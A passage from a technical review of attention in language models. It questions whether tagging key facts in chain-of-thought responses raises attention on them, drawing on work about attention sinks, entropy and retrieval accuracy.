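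The heads behaved fairly consistently. A head's kurtosis on half the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half, and different receiver heads tended to attend most to the same sentences. Most of these set out a plan, expressed doubt or checked earlier work. Calculations got little attention.

To test whether the favored sentences mattered, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for later sentences changed. The rank correlation between a sentence's receiver-head score and this change was 0.19. In a second test, they had the model continue its reasoning 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. The correlation between the score and the difference between the two sets of continuations was 0.22. Both correlations are positive but much too low to infer a sentence's influence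 from the attention it receives.

The tests are partly to blame, because blocking attention puts the model in an unusual state and the two tests agreed with each other at only 0.20 on pairs of sentences. Position is another complication, because later sentences compete with more sentences for attention but are also closer to the sentences that attend to them.

Removing the receiver heads gave a similarly modest result. The intact model solved 64.1% of a set of problems. With 512 of its 1,920 heads removed, it solved 27.7% if they were receiver heads and 37.3% if they were mostly other heads from the same layers. With 256 removed, the figures were 48.8% and 52.7%, too close to distinguish. Receiver heads do seem to matter more than others, but the difference was clear only when more than a quarter of all heads were removed.

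### Choosing heads for tagged text

Nguyen and colleagues averaged all the heads in the final layer, but none of the work described here supports that choice. AT2's largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini and spread across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A more convincing measurement would learn the coefficients from tagged problems, using the same model, and test them on held-out problems.

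In the ablations, an experimenter should hide the copies of a fact both together and one at a time, and treat the tag tokens as a separate piece of text. It would also make sense to measure the effect on the first reasoning step that uses the fact, because the final answer may depend on the fact only through that step. The same coefficients should also predict ablation effects on untagged prompts. Otherwise, a difference in weighted attention between tagged and untagged prompts might only mean that the measure works better on one kind of prompt.

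Using coefficients learned on one model or task for another is risky. Wu and colleagues found that retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and versions derived from it, but below 0.1 between model families. Transfer between tasks is less clear. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that training AT2 on general instructions worked about as well as training it on the task itself for ordinary questions and summaries, but poorly for planted false information. Hallucination detectors trained on attention weights, and methods that steer a model through selected heads, could also transfer poorly.

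Even coefficients that pass these checks would only predict influence. AT2 learns them by hiding text, not by disabling heads, so a head can get a large coefficient for attending to the right fact even if other heads pass that fact on. Attention also affects the probabilities of all possible next words, not just the one the model writes. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to the evidence for both. To show that tags help through particular heads, an experimenter would have to block those heads' attention to the tagged text and check whether tagging still helps.

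## Whether tagged facts received more attention in the published measurements

Nguyen and colleagues published two measurements of attention, and neither shows that tagging increased attention on the key facts. The first compared tagged and untagged facts in two large Llama models, and the measured attention on the facts was lower with tags. The second was the attention entropy of two small models that they trained to write tags.

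### Tags and facts in two Llama models

Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-405B on all their datasets, once with Highlighted Chain of Thought (HoT) and once with ordinary chain of thought (CoT), where the model reasons before answering but writes no tags. In the HoT responses, they scored the tag tokens separately from the fact tokens inside the tags. In the CoT responses, they scored the tokens that HoT would have tagged.

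Their formula takes the attention that each token receives from all positions in the final layer, and averages it over the heads and over the tokens in the group. The published table gives the results as percentages:

| Tokens | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-405B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key facts, CoT | 3.34 | 2.26 | 2.80 |
| Key facts inside tags, HoT | 2.79 | 1.85 | 2.32 |
| Tag tokens, HoT | 5.61 | 3.45 | 4.53 |
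| Facts and tags together, HoT | 8.40 | 5.30 | 6.85 |

Attention on the facts was 16% lower with tags in the smaller model and 18% lower in the larger one. The combined HoT figure of 6.85 includes attention on both the tags and the facts. It is more than twice the CoT figure of 2.80, which covers the facts alone, but all of the increase comes from the tags.

Nguyen and colleagues report the drop and call it surprising. They suggest that a tag may hold information about the fact it encloses, but a table of attention weights can't show whether it does.

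### Where the tags' attention came from

The paper also suggests that tags draw attention away from inessential tokens and so increase the model's relative focus on the facts. The table can't be used to test this because it has no figure for inessential tokens. The paper also concludes that tags received more attention than tokens outside them, but the table compares the tags only with the facts inside them.

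If the percentages are shares of all attention, subtraction gives some of the missing figures. Tokens other than the facts and tags received 97.20% with CoT and 93.15% with HoT, a fall of 4.05 points. The facts lost another 0.48 points. Together these losses equal the 4.53 points that went to the tags, so most of the tags' attention came from tokens other than the facts.

That is weaker support than it sounds, because attention weights always add up to 1, so any gain for the tags must come from other tokens. "Elsewhere" includes the first token, which is often an attention sink, as well as the instructions, the eight worked examples in the prompt, and the original question, which contains an untagged copy of every fact. The table doesn't show whether the lost attention came from filler words or from those untagged facts.

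On these numbers, the relative focus on the fact tokens decreased. They received 2.80% of attention with CoT and 2.32% with HoT, where the tags received 4.53%. Even leaving the tags out of the total, the facts' share with HoT was 2.43%, so they lost proportionally more attention than the other tokens did.

### Problems with the measurement

All of this assumes that the figures are shares, but the formula doesn't produce shares. In a text of *T* tokens, the weights from each of the *T* reading positions add up to 1, so the tokens' scores add up to *T* and average 1. Under the formula, a score of 2.80 means that a fact token received 2.8 times as much attention as the average token, whereas the table's label implies that all the fact tokens together received 2.8% of the attention.

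The combined row fits the label, which implies shares, better than the formula, which gives means. Its 6.85 is the sum of 2.32 for facts and 4.53 for tags, whereas a mean over both would lie between those two figures. Perhaps the formula is a mistake and the table is right, but the difference matters because it can reverse the comparison between tags and facts. One of the prompts tags the phrase "144 cans". Suppose that this fact takes three tokens and its pair of tags takes eight. If the figures are means, a tag token got almost twice as much attention as a fact token. If they are shares, a fact token got about 1.4 times as much as a tag token, because the tags' 4.53% is spread over more tokens.

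A token's share of attention also has to be compared with its share of the text. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which measured where special marker tokens direct their attention, makes this comparison for each kind of token. The markers' own names and descriptions together made up 2.5% of the tokens. The names alone received an average of 12.3% of the markers' attention in six of the layers and 3.5% in the others, which is more than their share of the text in both cases.

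Nguyen and colleagues give no such baseline, but a rough estimate is possible. In a separate experiment on six datasets, Llama-3.1-70B wrote an average of about 21 tags per HoT response. If each is an opening and closing pair that takes eight tokens, a response has about 170 tag tokens. The 5.61% of attention on tags would then be above the average per token only if the whole text had more than about 3,000 tokens. The text may well have been that long, because the prompt included eight worked examples, but those examples also contain tags, and Nguyen and colleagues don't say whether they counted them. If they did, part of the attention on tags was on facts from other problems.

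The two prompts also produce texts of very different lengths. On one set of reading questions, responses averaged 62 tokens with CoT and 469 with HoT, of which 361 were the copied question. Because early tokens tend to score higher, the length and order of the text affect the score even if the model attends to all tokens equally.

In an invented example, the question has 100 tokens, the answer has 60, and every position spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see. With CoT, a fact token at position 50 gets a score of 1.18. With HoT, the model first copies the question, so the same token appears again at position 150 and the answer starts at position 201. Ignoring the extra length of the tags, the copy scores 0.56, less than half the CoT score. The drop is even larger as a share of all attention.

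This assumes that the CoT score counts the facts in the original question, which Nguyen and colleagues do not state explicitly. If it counts facts restated in the answer, which come late in the text, the bias could be in the opposite direction. Either way, a drop of 17% is too small to show that tags made the model neglect the facts. The comparison between a tag and the fact inside it is safer, because the two are next to each other and nearly the same positions can attend to both.

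Attention may also split between the original fact and its tagged copy, but the HoT score covers only the copy. If the figures are shares of attention, the untagged originals would need just 0.48% to make up the whole loss. That seems easy to reach, so total attention on the facts may well have gone up. But the same could happen if the model repeated the question without tags.

The choice of the final layer is harder to defend. *A Implies B* (2024) looked for the heads that Mistral 7B uses to solve small logic problems, and found that those concentrating on the correct fact or answer were in layers 16 to 19 of 32. If Llama's useful heads are also in the middle layers, tags could increase or reduce attention on the facts there without any sign of it in the final layer. *A Implies B* also recorded attention at a single position, just before the answer, and divided the attention on the facts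 by the attention on the relevant part of the prompt, which avoids most of the problems with length and order.

Finally, the table averages over all responses, right and wrong. If attention on tags or facts helped, it should be higher in the problems that tagging fixed than in those it didn't. Attention on a tagged fact can also do harm if the model has copied the fact wrongly. Nguyen and colleagues describe a question about Korean immigrants in which Llama-3.1-70B miscopied "231 women and children" as 201. It then correctly subtracted 201 from the 802 men, which gave the wrong answer. A model that relied less on its own copy might have got this right.

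The evidence connecting attention to hallucination is even weaker. Nguyen and colleagues measured attention with the Llama models but hallucination with Gemini-1.5-Flash, whose attention weights aren't available to outsiders. No model has both measurements, so these results can't show whether responses with more attention on tags contained fewer hallucinations. Average accuracy did rise along with average attention on tags in both Llama models, but the two could have risen together for many reasons.

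A better comparison would correct these problems and include a prompt that repeats the question without tags and another that tags unimportant phrases. Nguyen and colleagues tested accuracy with the first prompt and with a variant that had misplaced tags in the answers, but they report no attention figures for either.

### Entropy in two small fine-tuned models

The second measurement comes from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have roughly 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on answers in the CoT format and another on answers in the HoT format. After training, the HoT versions could copy the question and add tags without any worked examples in the prompt.

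They then tested all the versions on several sets of problems unlike the training data. One was PuzzleTrivial, a set of familiar puzzles with a changed detail that makes the usual solution wrong. One puzzle asks how many pairs of lions there will be after 13 months if each fertile pair produces another pair every month, but the lions are permanently infertile. The CoT version of Qwen did not account for the infertility and calculated 8,192 pairs, while the HoT version tagged it and answered that there would still be one pair.

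Nguyen and colleagues measured attention entropy on the same puzzles. It was lower after HoT training, which they describe as a sign of more focused attention. Their accuracy figures are consistent with a test of 80 puzzles, so the table also shows about how many each version solved.

| Model | Training | Attention entropy | Accuracy | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 1.671 | 11.20% | 9 |
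| | CoT | 1.847 | 13.75% | 11 |
| | HoT | 1.524 | 18.75% | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 2.150 | 13.75% | 11 |
| | CoT | 2.141 | 28.75% | 23 |
| | HoT | 1.773 | 38.75% | 31 |

In both models, the HoT version had the lowest entropy and the highest accuracy. But CoT training raised accuracy slightly in Llama even though entropy also rose, and it doubled accuracy in Qwen while leaving entropy almost unchanged. Something other than more concentrated attention must have produced most of the gain in Qwen, and it may also account for part of the gain from HoT training.

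Qwen is the stronger of the two exceptions because it solved 12 more puzzles with CoT training, while Llama solved only about two more, which could easily be chance. Llama solved only four more puzzles with HoT than with CoT training, so this part of the evidence for tags is also weak. Comparing the two models also counts against the idea that more concentrated attention leads to better answers, since every version of Qwen had higher entropy than the corresponding version of Llama and solved more puzzles. This is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each model, though, because different models may have different normal levels of entropy.

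If the entropies use natural logarithms, Qwen's 2.150 is equivalent to a head dividing its attention evenly among 8.6 tokens, and its 1.773 to 5.9 tokens. Llama's entropies are equivalent to 5.3 tokens before training, 6.3 after CoT training and 4.6 after HoT training. So HoT training narrowed the attention noticeably, at least in Qwen.

A drop in entropy doesn't show which tokens receive the attention, and the tags themselves could cause it. Suppose that a head divides its attention evenly among ten tokens of a key fact, which gives an entropy of 2.30. The model then adds a tag that takes half of the attention. The entropy falls to 1.84, which looks like better focus, even though every token of the fact now gets half as much attention. This is a realistic possibility because, in the larger Llama models, the tags drew more attention in total than the facts inside them.

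Entropy also depends on length. A head that spreads its attention evenly has an entropy of 2.30 over ten tokens and 3.00 over 20, although it is equally unfocused in both cases. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) corrects for this by dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of tokens that the head can attend to. Nguyen and colleagues' formula does not include this correction or specify which heads, layers and positions the average covers. Copying the question makes a response longer, which would tend to raise the entropy of the HoT versions and hide some of the narrowing. But a response that takes the lions' infertility into account can end early, while one that misses it goes on to calculate 13 months of births. Correcting for length could therefore make the difference larger or smaller.

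### Entropy and errors in long texts

The idea that high entropy goes with poor results has better support in a very different setting. *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines a way to reduce computation on long texts. The method splits the text into pieces, and the model processes each piece without attending to the others. Only the question at the end can attend to all of them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and other models without fine-tuning, so the models had not been trained on input split this way.

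Results got much worse as the number of pieces grew. In texts of about 8,000 tokens, Llama's score on finding planted items fell from 99.5% with normal processing to 41% with eight pieces and zero with 32. The entropy of the attention from the question, averaged over all layers and heads, also rose with the number of pieces. In a test of predicting text, this entropy had a correlation of about 0.95 with the model's error, and other tasks showed a similar pattern.

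Entropy and errors could be this strongly correlated without one causing the other. Splitting the text disturbs the model in several ways at once, and more pieces disturb it more, which could raise both. Zhang and colleagues recognized this and tried to lower the entropy directly.

One of their methods let each head attend only to the few pieces that scored highest, two by default. This improved the results, especially with many pieces, and sometimes pushed the entropy below its level in normal processing. But the results were still worse than with normal processing, so entropy can't have been the whole problem. In another test, they gave the model the key vectors from normal processing, which should repair much of the attention pattern, but kept the value vectors from the separate pieces. On tasks other than text prediction, this did not always beat their other methods, and they concluded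 that the value vectors matter too.

Concentrating attention on fewer pieces helped in one task and hurt in another. With 64 pieces, the model was best at finding planted items when each head could attend to two pieces (24.88%), and did far worse with ten (5.25%). For learning a task from examples, five pieces worked better than one (36% versus 26%). An arithmetic problem with six tagged numbers may be more like learning from examples, since a model that concentrates on one number and neglects the other five will probably get it wrong.

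The other method is closer to tagging. Zhang and colleagues put the same short prefix in front of every piece to serve as a shared attention sink. This lowered the entropy, though not to normal, and improved the results. The wording of the prefix hardly mattered, and even line breaks could work, which suggests that the prefix mainly absorbed excess attention. Tags might lower entropy in the same way, without increasing the model's attention to the facts inside them.

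## What attention on a tag token carries

Nguyen and colleagues found that tags drew more attention than the facts inside them, and they suggest that a tag's internal state may contain information about the text it encloses. If so, attending to a tag is an indirect way of attending to the fact. But the tag could also be an attention sink, a token that receives a head's surplus attention. In that case, attention on the tag would not be attention on the fact, even indirectly.

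Nguyen and colleagues base the suggestion on two earlier papers. One, by Darcet and colleagues (2023), concerns vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. By their account, these models attended strongly to an unimportant background patch that held information about the whole image. Registers are extra tokens that give a vision transformer a separate place to store such information. The other paper, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* by Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), is an odd choice because they concluded that attention sinks mostly store spare attention and may add no information to the output.

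### Why models develop attention sinks

An attention head with no relevant tokens to attend to would add a mixture of unrelated value vectors to the residual stream if it spread its attention evenly. It can avoid this by putting nearly all its attention on one token with a very short value vector, which keeps the head's output close to zero. The first token is a convenient choice because every later position can attend to it.

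Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, had Llama-2-13B process a book of 65,000 tokens while attending to only the 1,024 most recent ones. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it was choosing between, rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with four line breaks raised it only to 5.60. Removing attention sinks such as these first tokens can therefore ruin a model's output even if their content is irrelevant.

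Gu and colleagues found sinks in Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the models in the tagging study. The first token received more than 0.3 of the attention on average in 99% of the model's heads, and in 91% when the text consisted of random tokens. Its value vectors were also much shorter than those of other tokens, as with the separators in BERT. To test whether softmax was responsible, they trained models of up to a billion parameters with a different formula that does not make the attention weights add up to 1, and no sinks appeared.

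Even if nearly every head already has a sink at the start of the text, a tag could still become one, because sinks can also form later. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens more than a thousand positions into a text that behaved normally up to layer 22 of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and then became sinks. A measurement in the final layer, like the one for tags, would include sinks of this kind. However, the same paper found none in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model.

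### Sinks that carry a signal

The best recent account of sinks suggests that the same attention pattern can have two quite different functions. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish sinks that let a head do nothing from "broadcast" sinks, which add the same vector to many positions. An attention map can't tell them apart, but the value vectors can. Suppose that a head gives at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention to a sink *s*, and that its output has a length of at most $\delta$. Then

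$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $\|v_s\|$ is the length of the sink's value vector and $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector in the input. If the head gives the sink 0.9 of its attention, the longest value vector has length 5 and the output is no longer than 0.1, the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 0.67. A sink with a value vector of normal length must be adding something.

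Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in a large vision transformer. In the early and middle layers, the sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of ordinary tokens. The deeper layers had broadcasting sinks, which had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position. In a version of the model with registers, the registers took over most of the sink attention. Most of these register sinks had short value vectors, and a smaller group were broadcasting. So the comparison with registers is weaker evidence that tags hold information than Nguyen and colleagues suppose.

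Experiments confirmed the difference between empty and broadcast sinks. Setting an empty sink's value vector to zero changed the model's final representation of the image very little, while blocking attention to the sink changed it much more. For a broadcast sink, both changes had a large effect. But replacing its value vector with one from a sink in another image had a much smaller effect, which suggests that the sink sent largely the same signal whatever the image showed. A tag could likewise influence the answer without holding the fact itself, for example by signaling that a fact has just ended.

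Vision transformers differ from chatbots in important ways. For example, every patch can attend to every other patch, so evidence from language models is more relevant.

### Separators and label words that hold information

In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) noticed that commas, periods and line breaks received much of the attention when Llama-3-8B-Instruct worked on a school mathematics problem. They suspected that these separators summarize the text before them. To test this without retraining the model, they let each position attend only to the first three tokens, all earlier separators and the 256 nearest tokens. They compared this with versions that could not attend to the distant separators. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The memory column gives the share of the usual key and value vectors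 that the model had to store for GSM8K.

| Visible tokens | Memory | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 77.79% | 65.72% |
| First 3, separators, nearest 256 | 47% | 77.18% | 64.68% |
| First 3, nearest 380 | 48% | 70.89% | 63.39% |
| First 3, nearest 256 | 26% | 69.67% | 62.10% |

Keeping the separators instead of more nearby tokens raised the GSM8K score by over six points with about the same memory. Keeping tokens at fixed intervals also worked much less well than keeping separators, so separators seem to hold more information than arbitrary tokens do.

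This is weaker evidence about key facts than it first appears, because a typical problem in the paper takes little more than 100 tokens, including its solution. The 256 nearest tokens would therefore usually include the whole question with all its numbers, and the separators probably helped mainly by preserving information from the eight worked examples earlier in the prompt. In a second experiment, which is closer to what tags would have to do, Chen and colleagues hid a sentence in a long text and removed the model's access to that sentence's tokens, apart from any separators. The model could still retrieve the sentence in most cases but failed without the separators, so they do carry some specific details.

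Label words provide similar evidence. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, classification tasks with one worked example per category, such as a movie review followed by the label "Positive". They stopped the label words from attending to the text before them. Doing this in the first five layers changed many of the models' answers. Doing it in the last five layers, or isolating random words instead, made little difference. So the label words seem to gather information about the examples in the early layers.

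They then removed the examples and kept only the internal states of the label words and of formatting words such as "Review:". GPT-J's accuracy fell only from 56.82% to 55.59%, while GPT2-XL's fell further, from 51.90% to 45.04%. When they gave GPT-J the same words as plain text, its accuracy was 40.83%, so the states must have held information that the words themselves did not. States from random words, together with the formatting, gave 31.51%. However, some non-label words' states also held useful information. Of 20 random sets of these other words, the one that best reproduced GPT-J's original answers had an accuracy of 52.34%.

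These experiments show that ordinary language models store information about a passage in later tokens, even though nobody trained them to do so. But recording that a review is positive takes much less information than recording that a problem mentions 144 cans. More attention on such a token also doesn't necessarily help. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) found that adding commas at clause boundaries improved small models' predictions, but that increasing attention on punctuation, articles and prepositions brought no consistent gain.

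A little training may increase how much information separators hold. After 200 steps of fine-tuning with the restricted attention, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 77.63% on GSM8K, slightly above the original model's 77.26% with full attention. The small models that learned to write tags might also have learned to store facts in them. But unlike Chen and colleagues' models, they could always read the facts directly, so storing facts in tags would have helped them less.

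### What opening and closing tags can hold

A closing tag, like a period or a label word, comes after the text it would have to summarize. An opening tag comes before the tagged text, so it can attend to the fact only in the original question. But the model also predicts the first word of the fact at the opening tag's last token. By the late layers, that token's internal state should therefore contain a good deal of information about the word, which for the tagged phrase "144 cans" would probably be the number.

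Nguyen and colleagues' score combines opening and closing tags. Reporting them separately would be an easy first check. If tags draw attention because they summarize facts, closing tags should generally draw more of it than opening tags, after a correction for position. If opening tags draw just as much, they probably do so for some other reason.

The model may attend to earlier tags to write new ones. In Highlighted Chain of Thought, each fact has a numbered tag, and the answer has to use the matching number. The model must determine when to open and close each tag and which number to give it, and the earlier tags are an obvious source of that information. Formatting can matter a lot. Wang and colleagues found that without the states of the formatting words, their models often answered with common words like "the" instead of a label.

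This explanation is more plausible because the attention was measured in the final layer. Whatever a head reads there can affect only the probabilities of the next token, because no later layer can use it for further reasoning. It would help to measure attention separately where the model is about to write a tag and where it is about to write a number. If most of the attention on tags comes from positions where the model is about to write a tag, it is weak evidence of how the model uses the facts.

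Closing tags probably hold some information about the facts they enclose, since periods and commas seem to hold information in a closely related Llama model. It is much less clear that the model relies on this information, because the same facts also appear in the original question and inside the tags.

### Weighting attention by value vectors

Taking the value vectors into account could reverse the ranking of tags and facts. Averaged over the two Llama models, the attention figures were 4.53% for tags and 2.32% for the facts inside them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the tags' value vectors are 0.2 times as long as those of the facts. If a fact's value vector has length 1, the weighted figures are

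$$4.53 \times 0.2 = 0.91 \quad \text{for tags}, \qquad 2.32 \times 1 = 2.32 \quad \text{for facts.}$$

The facts would then contribute about 2.6 times as much as the tags, although the tags got almost twice as much attention. The facts would contribute more than the tags at any ratio below about 0.51. With the same invented ratio, tags and facts together would total 3.23, which is 15% more than the 2.80 for the facts in ordinary chain of thought. Without the weighting, the total more than doubles.

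A ratio of 0.2 is realistic for an empty sink, but the attention table doesn't show whether it applies to tags. If the value vectors are equally long, the original ranking stands. A real calculation would also have to multiply weights by value vectors within each head before summing, because the heads that attend most to the tags may be the ones where the tags' value vectors are shortest.

The length of the value vector does seem to matter in practice. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) found that their detector relied mainly on sinks with long value vectors, though they note that this is only a correlation.

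### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

A long value vector would rule out an empty sink, but it would not show that the tag holds the fact. That takes experiments that change what the tag contributes. The explanations predict different results:

| What the tag holds | Length of its value vector | Effect of setting the value vector to zero | Effect of using the value vector from another version of the problem |
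|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | Short | Small | Small |
| A general signal, such as "a fact ended here" | Normal | Noticeable | Small |
| The fact itself | Normal | Noticeable | The answer moves towards the other version's answer |

Blocking attention to the tags could change the answer in all three cases, because the attention shifts to other tokens. Comparing this effect with that of setting the tags' value vectors to zero would help separate a tag's content from its role as a sink.

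The last column is a form of activation patching applied to the value vectors at the tags in every layer. If the answer didn't change, the result would be inconclusive, because the model could still get the fact from other copies of it.

A stricter test would let the tags attend to the facts as usual but stop the answer from attending to any copy of the facts. If the model still solved the problem, the number must have reached the answer through some other token. Hiding the tags from the answer as well would show whether the number came through them. The experimenter should also try hiding an equal number of commas and periods instead of the tags, since those can hold information about the facts too. Nguyen and colleagues recorded only attention weights, so their results are compatible with every row of the table.

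## Whether attention on the evidence goes with correct answers

If attention on the key facts helps a model, it should answer correctly more often when those facts get more attention. This pattern is fairly strong when the model has to copy one item from a long text, but weaker in most other tests.

### Competition for attention

The strongest evidence comes from a simple retrieval test. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked five small models for the river's code. The rest of the text was either neutral filler, such as random words, or more sentences in the same format, each giving a code for some noun.

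For each text, Liu recorded the loss, which is how far the log-probability of the right code fell compared with a prompt that had no added text. To measure attention, Liu chose the eight heads in each model that attended most to the evidence in the short prompt. The score, *a\**, is the attention mass from the last token of the prompt to the evidence, averaged over these heads.

Over 126,473 trials, log(1/*a\**) explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the text's length explained only 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed at 96% or higher even with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, but competing sentences cut it to between 11% and 21% in texts of 8,000 tokens or more.

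Most of the loss came from sentences that gave the river a competing code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% without a competing code and 25% to 52% with at least one. But the prompt doesn't indicate which code is right, so copying a competing one is hardly a mistake. With exactly one competing code, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a mean loss of 1.37 in texts of 2,048 tokens, about the same as a model would have if it picked one of the two codes at random and gave it a probability of 0.93. The correlation may therefore mainly show that these heads attend to whichever code the model is about to copy.

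An arithmetic problem with tagged facts rarely contradicts itself, so the trials without rivals are a better comparison. In those trials, log(1/*a\**) explained only 2% to 10% of the variance. The models made few errors there, which left little to explain, but the evidence is still weakest in the trials most relevant to tagging.

More attention also didn't always help. Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss stayed near zero until *a\** fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. If the facts in a tagged problem already get enough attention, extra attention from tagging may make no difference. Liu did not intervene on attention and describes the evidence as predictive, not causal.

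Gao, Chen and Huang's *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found a similar pattern with questions that did have one right answer, in models of up to 80 billion parameters. They mixed a passage containing the answer with easy filler and "hard distractors", passages on a related topic that did not contain the answer. Accuracy usually fell fastest as hard distractors replaced the first 10% of the filler. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, that first 10% caused 58% of the total drop.

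The softmax formula predicts a curve of this shape. Suppose a model reads the right passage along with 100 others of equal length. The right passage has a match score of 9, each hard distractor 8 and each filler passage 1. The right passage then gets 97% of the attention if all the others are filler, 21% if ten are hard distractors, and 3% if all of them are hard distractors. But related passages can also mislead a model through their content, so the similar curves don't prove that lost attention caused the errors.

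### Wrong answers with no text competing for attention

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into the evidence and the question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 out of 1,000 general knowledge problems word for word, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than without filler.

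They then masked the filler, so that the models could attend only to the evidence and the question. The filler's only remaining effect was to put more distance between the two. Accuracy still fell on every task:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | Change with 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral-7B, no filler | Change with 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed variables | 97.0% | −50.0 points | 66.0% | −34.0 points |
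| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1% | −19.6 points | 64.5% | −15.1 points |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8% | −21.1 points | 53.8% | −11.8 points |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3% | −50.0 points | 34.8% | −7.9 points |

So keeping a model's attention off irrelevant text is not enough to make it answer correctly. But attention on the evidence may have fallen, because match scores depend partly on distance. Even with the filler masked, attention can shift from the evidence to the question or to an attention sink.

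Liu replied that masking itself does harm. With Qwen2.5-1.5B and 32,000 tokens of filler, masking the filler lowered accuracy on the retrieval task by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy at all. This is likely because masking creates a long gap in the position numbers, which did not occur in the model's training. The harm varied between models and was small in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

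Liu's result undermines the conclusion that length alone causes the drop, at least for retrieval, but it is less decisive for reasoning. On general knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text, and 53.9% when that text was masked. It scored 36.0% with visible blank space, so some kinds of filler do lower accuracy. Liu's reply also doesn't show that attending to the right text is enough, because models still gave wrong answers when the filler was masked and they couldn't attend to it.

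### Concentrated attention, wherever it lands

A different approach is to ignore what a model attends to and measure only how concentrated its attention is. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, call their method HeadEntropy. For each head and position, it computes

$$1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

where $p_j$ is the attention weight on token *j*, and then averages over positions and heads. The result is 0 if all the attention is on one token and approaches 1 as it spreads out. The same number measures how easily a small change in the match scores would alter the weights. Ostmeier and colleagues reasoned that training leaves concentrated patterns mostly unchanged, so spread-out attention may be a sign that an answer doesn't rest on anything the model has learned well.

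They tested this on five models and five datasets, using AUROC to measure how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones. They also tested the mean Lookback ratio, which compares attention on the prompt with attention on text the model has already written.

| Dataset | Concentration of attention | Share of attention on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.693 | 0.719 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several passages) | 0.668 | 0.596 |
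| MedMCQA (medical multiple choice) | 0.806 | 0.596 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.879 | 0.376 |
| Mean | 0.736 | 0.586 |

Much of the difference between the means comes from the mathematics problems, where correct answers tended to have less attention on the prompt. This may be because solving a mathematics problem involves many intermediate results, which the model has to read from its own output. Without the mathematics problems, the means are 0.700 and 0.639.

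Like attention entropy, HeadEntropy's score doesn't depend on which tokens get the attention, so it can't show that a model is focusing on key facts. A head that does nothing and puts nearly all its attention on a sink scores close to 0, which counts as a sign of a correct answer. The score also worked on TriviaQA, where the prompt contains no passage with the answer. Text length may explain some of its success, because attention can spread over more tokens in a longer text, and models often write more on problems they find hard.

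Concentration can also be a bad sign. Guo and Ren (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, traced how information from supplied documents reached the answer. The flow was too concentrated in failed answers and drew more broadly on the evidence in correct ones. They traced influence through the model rather than attention weights, but the result makes sense for questions that require several facts.

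*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found essentially no relationship between how sharply models focused their attention on parts of an image and whether they answered correctly. Across 3,090 cases, the correlation between the entropy of attention over the image and a correct answer was −0.012. The models still needed the parts they attended to most, since hiding the most attended 30% of image patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in one model and 11.3 in another.

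### Right attention, wrong answer

Several studies find that models often attend to the right evidence and still answer wrongly. *SelfElicit* (Liu, Amjad and colleagues, 2025), the study closest to tagged text, gave language models passages with known evidence sentences. In the deeper layers, those sentences received much more attention per token than the others, even when the model answered wrongly. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B failed to use a sentence giving an organization's founding year as 1941, although it attended to that sentence enough for the paper's method to pick it out.

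*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for questions about images, using evidence regions that people had marked. One model attended to the right part of a picture, but its answer wrongly linked the brand Logitech with the phrase "nano receiver". The researchers suspect that the two often appear together in the training text and that this outweighed the picture.

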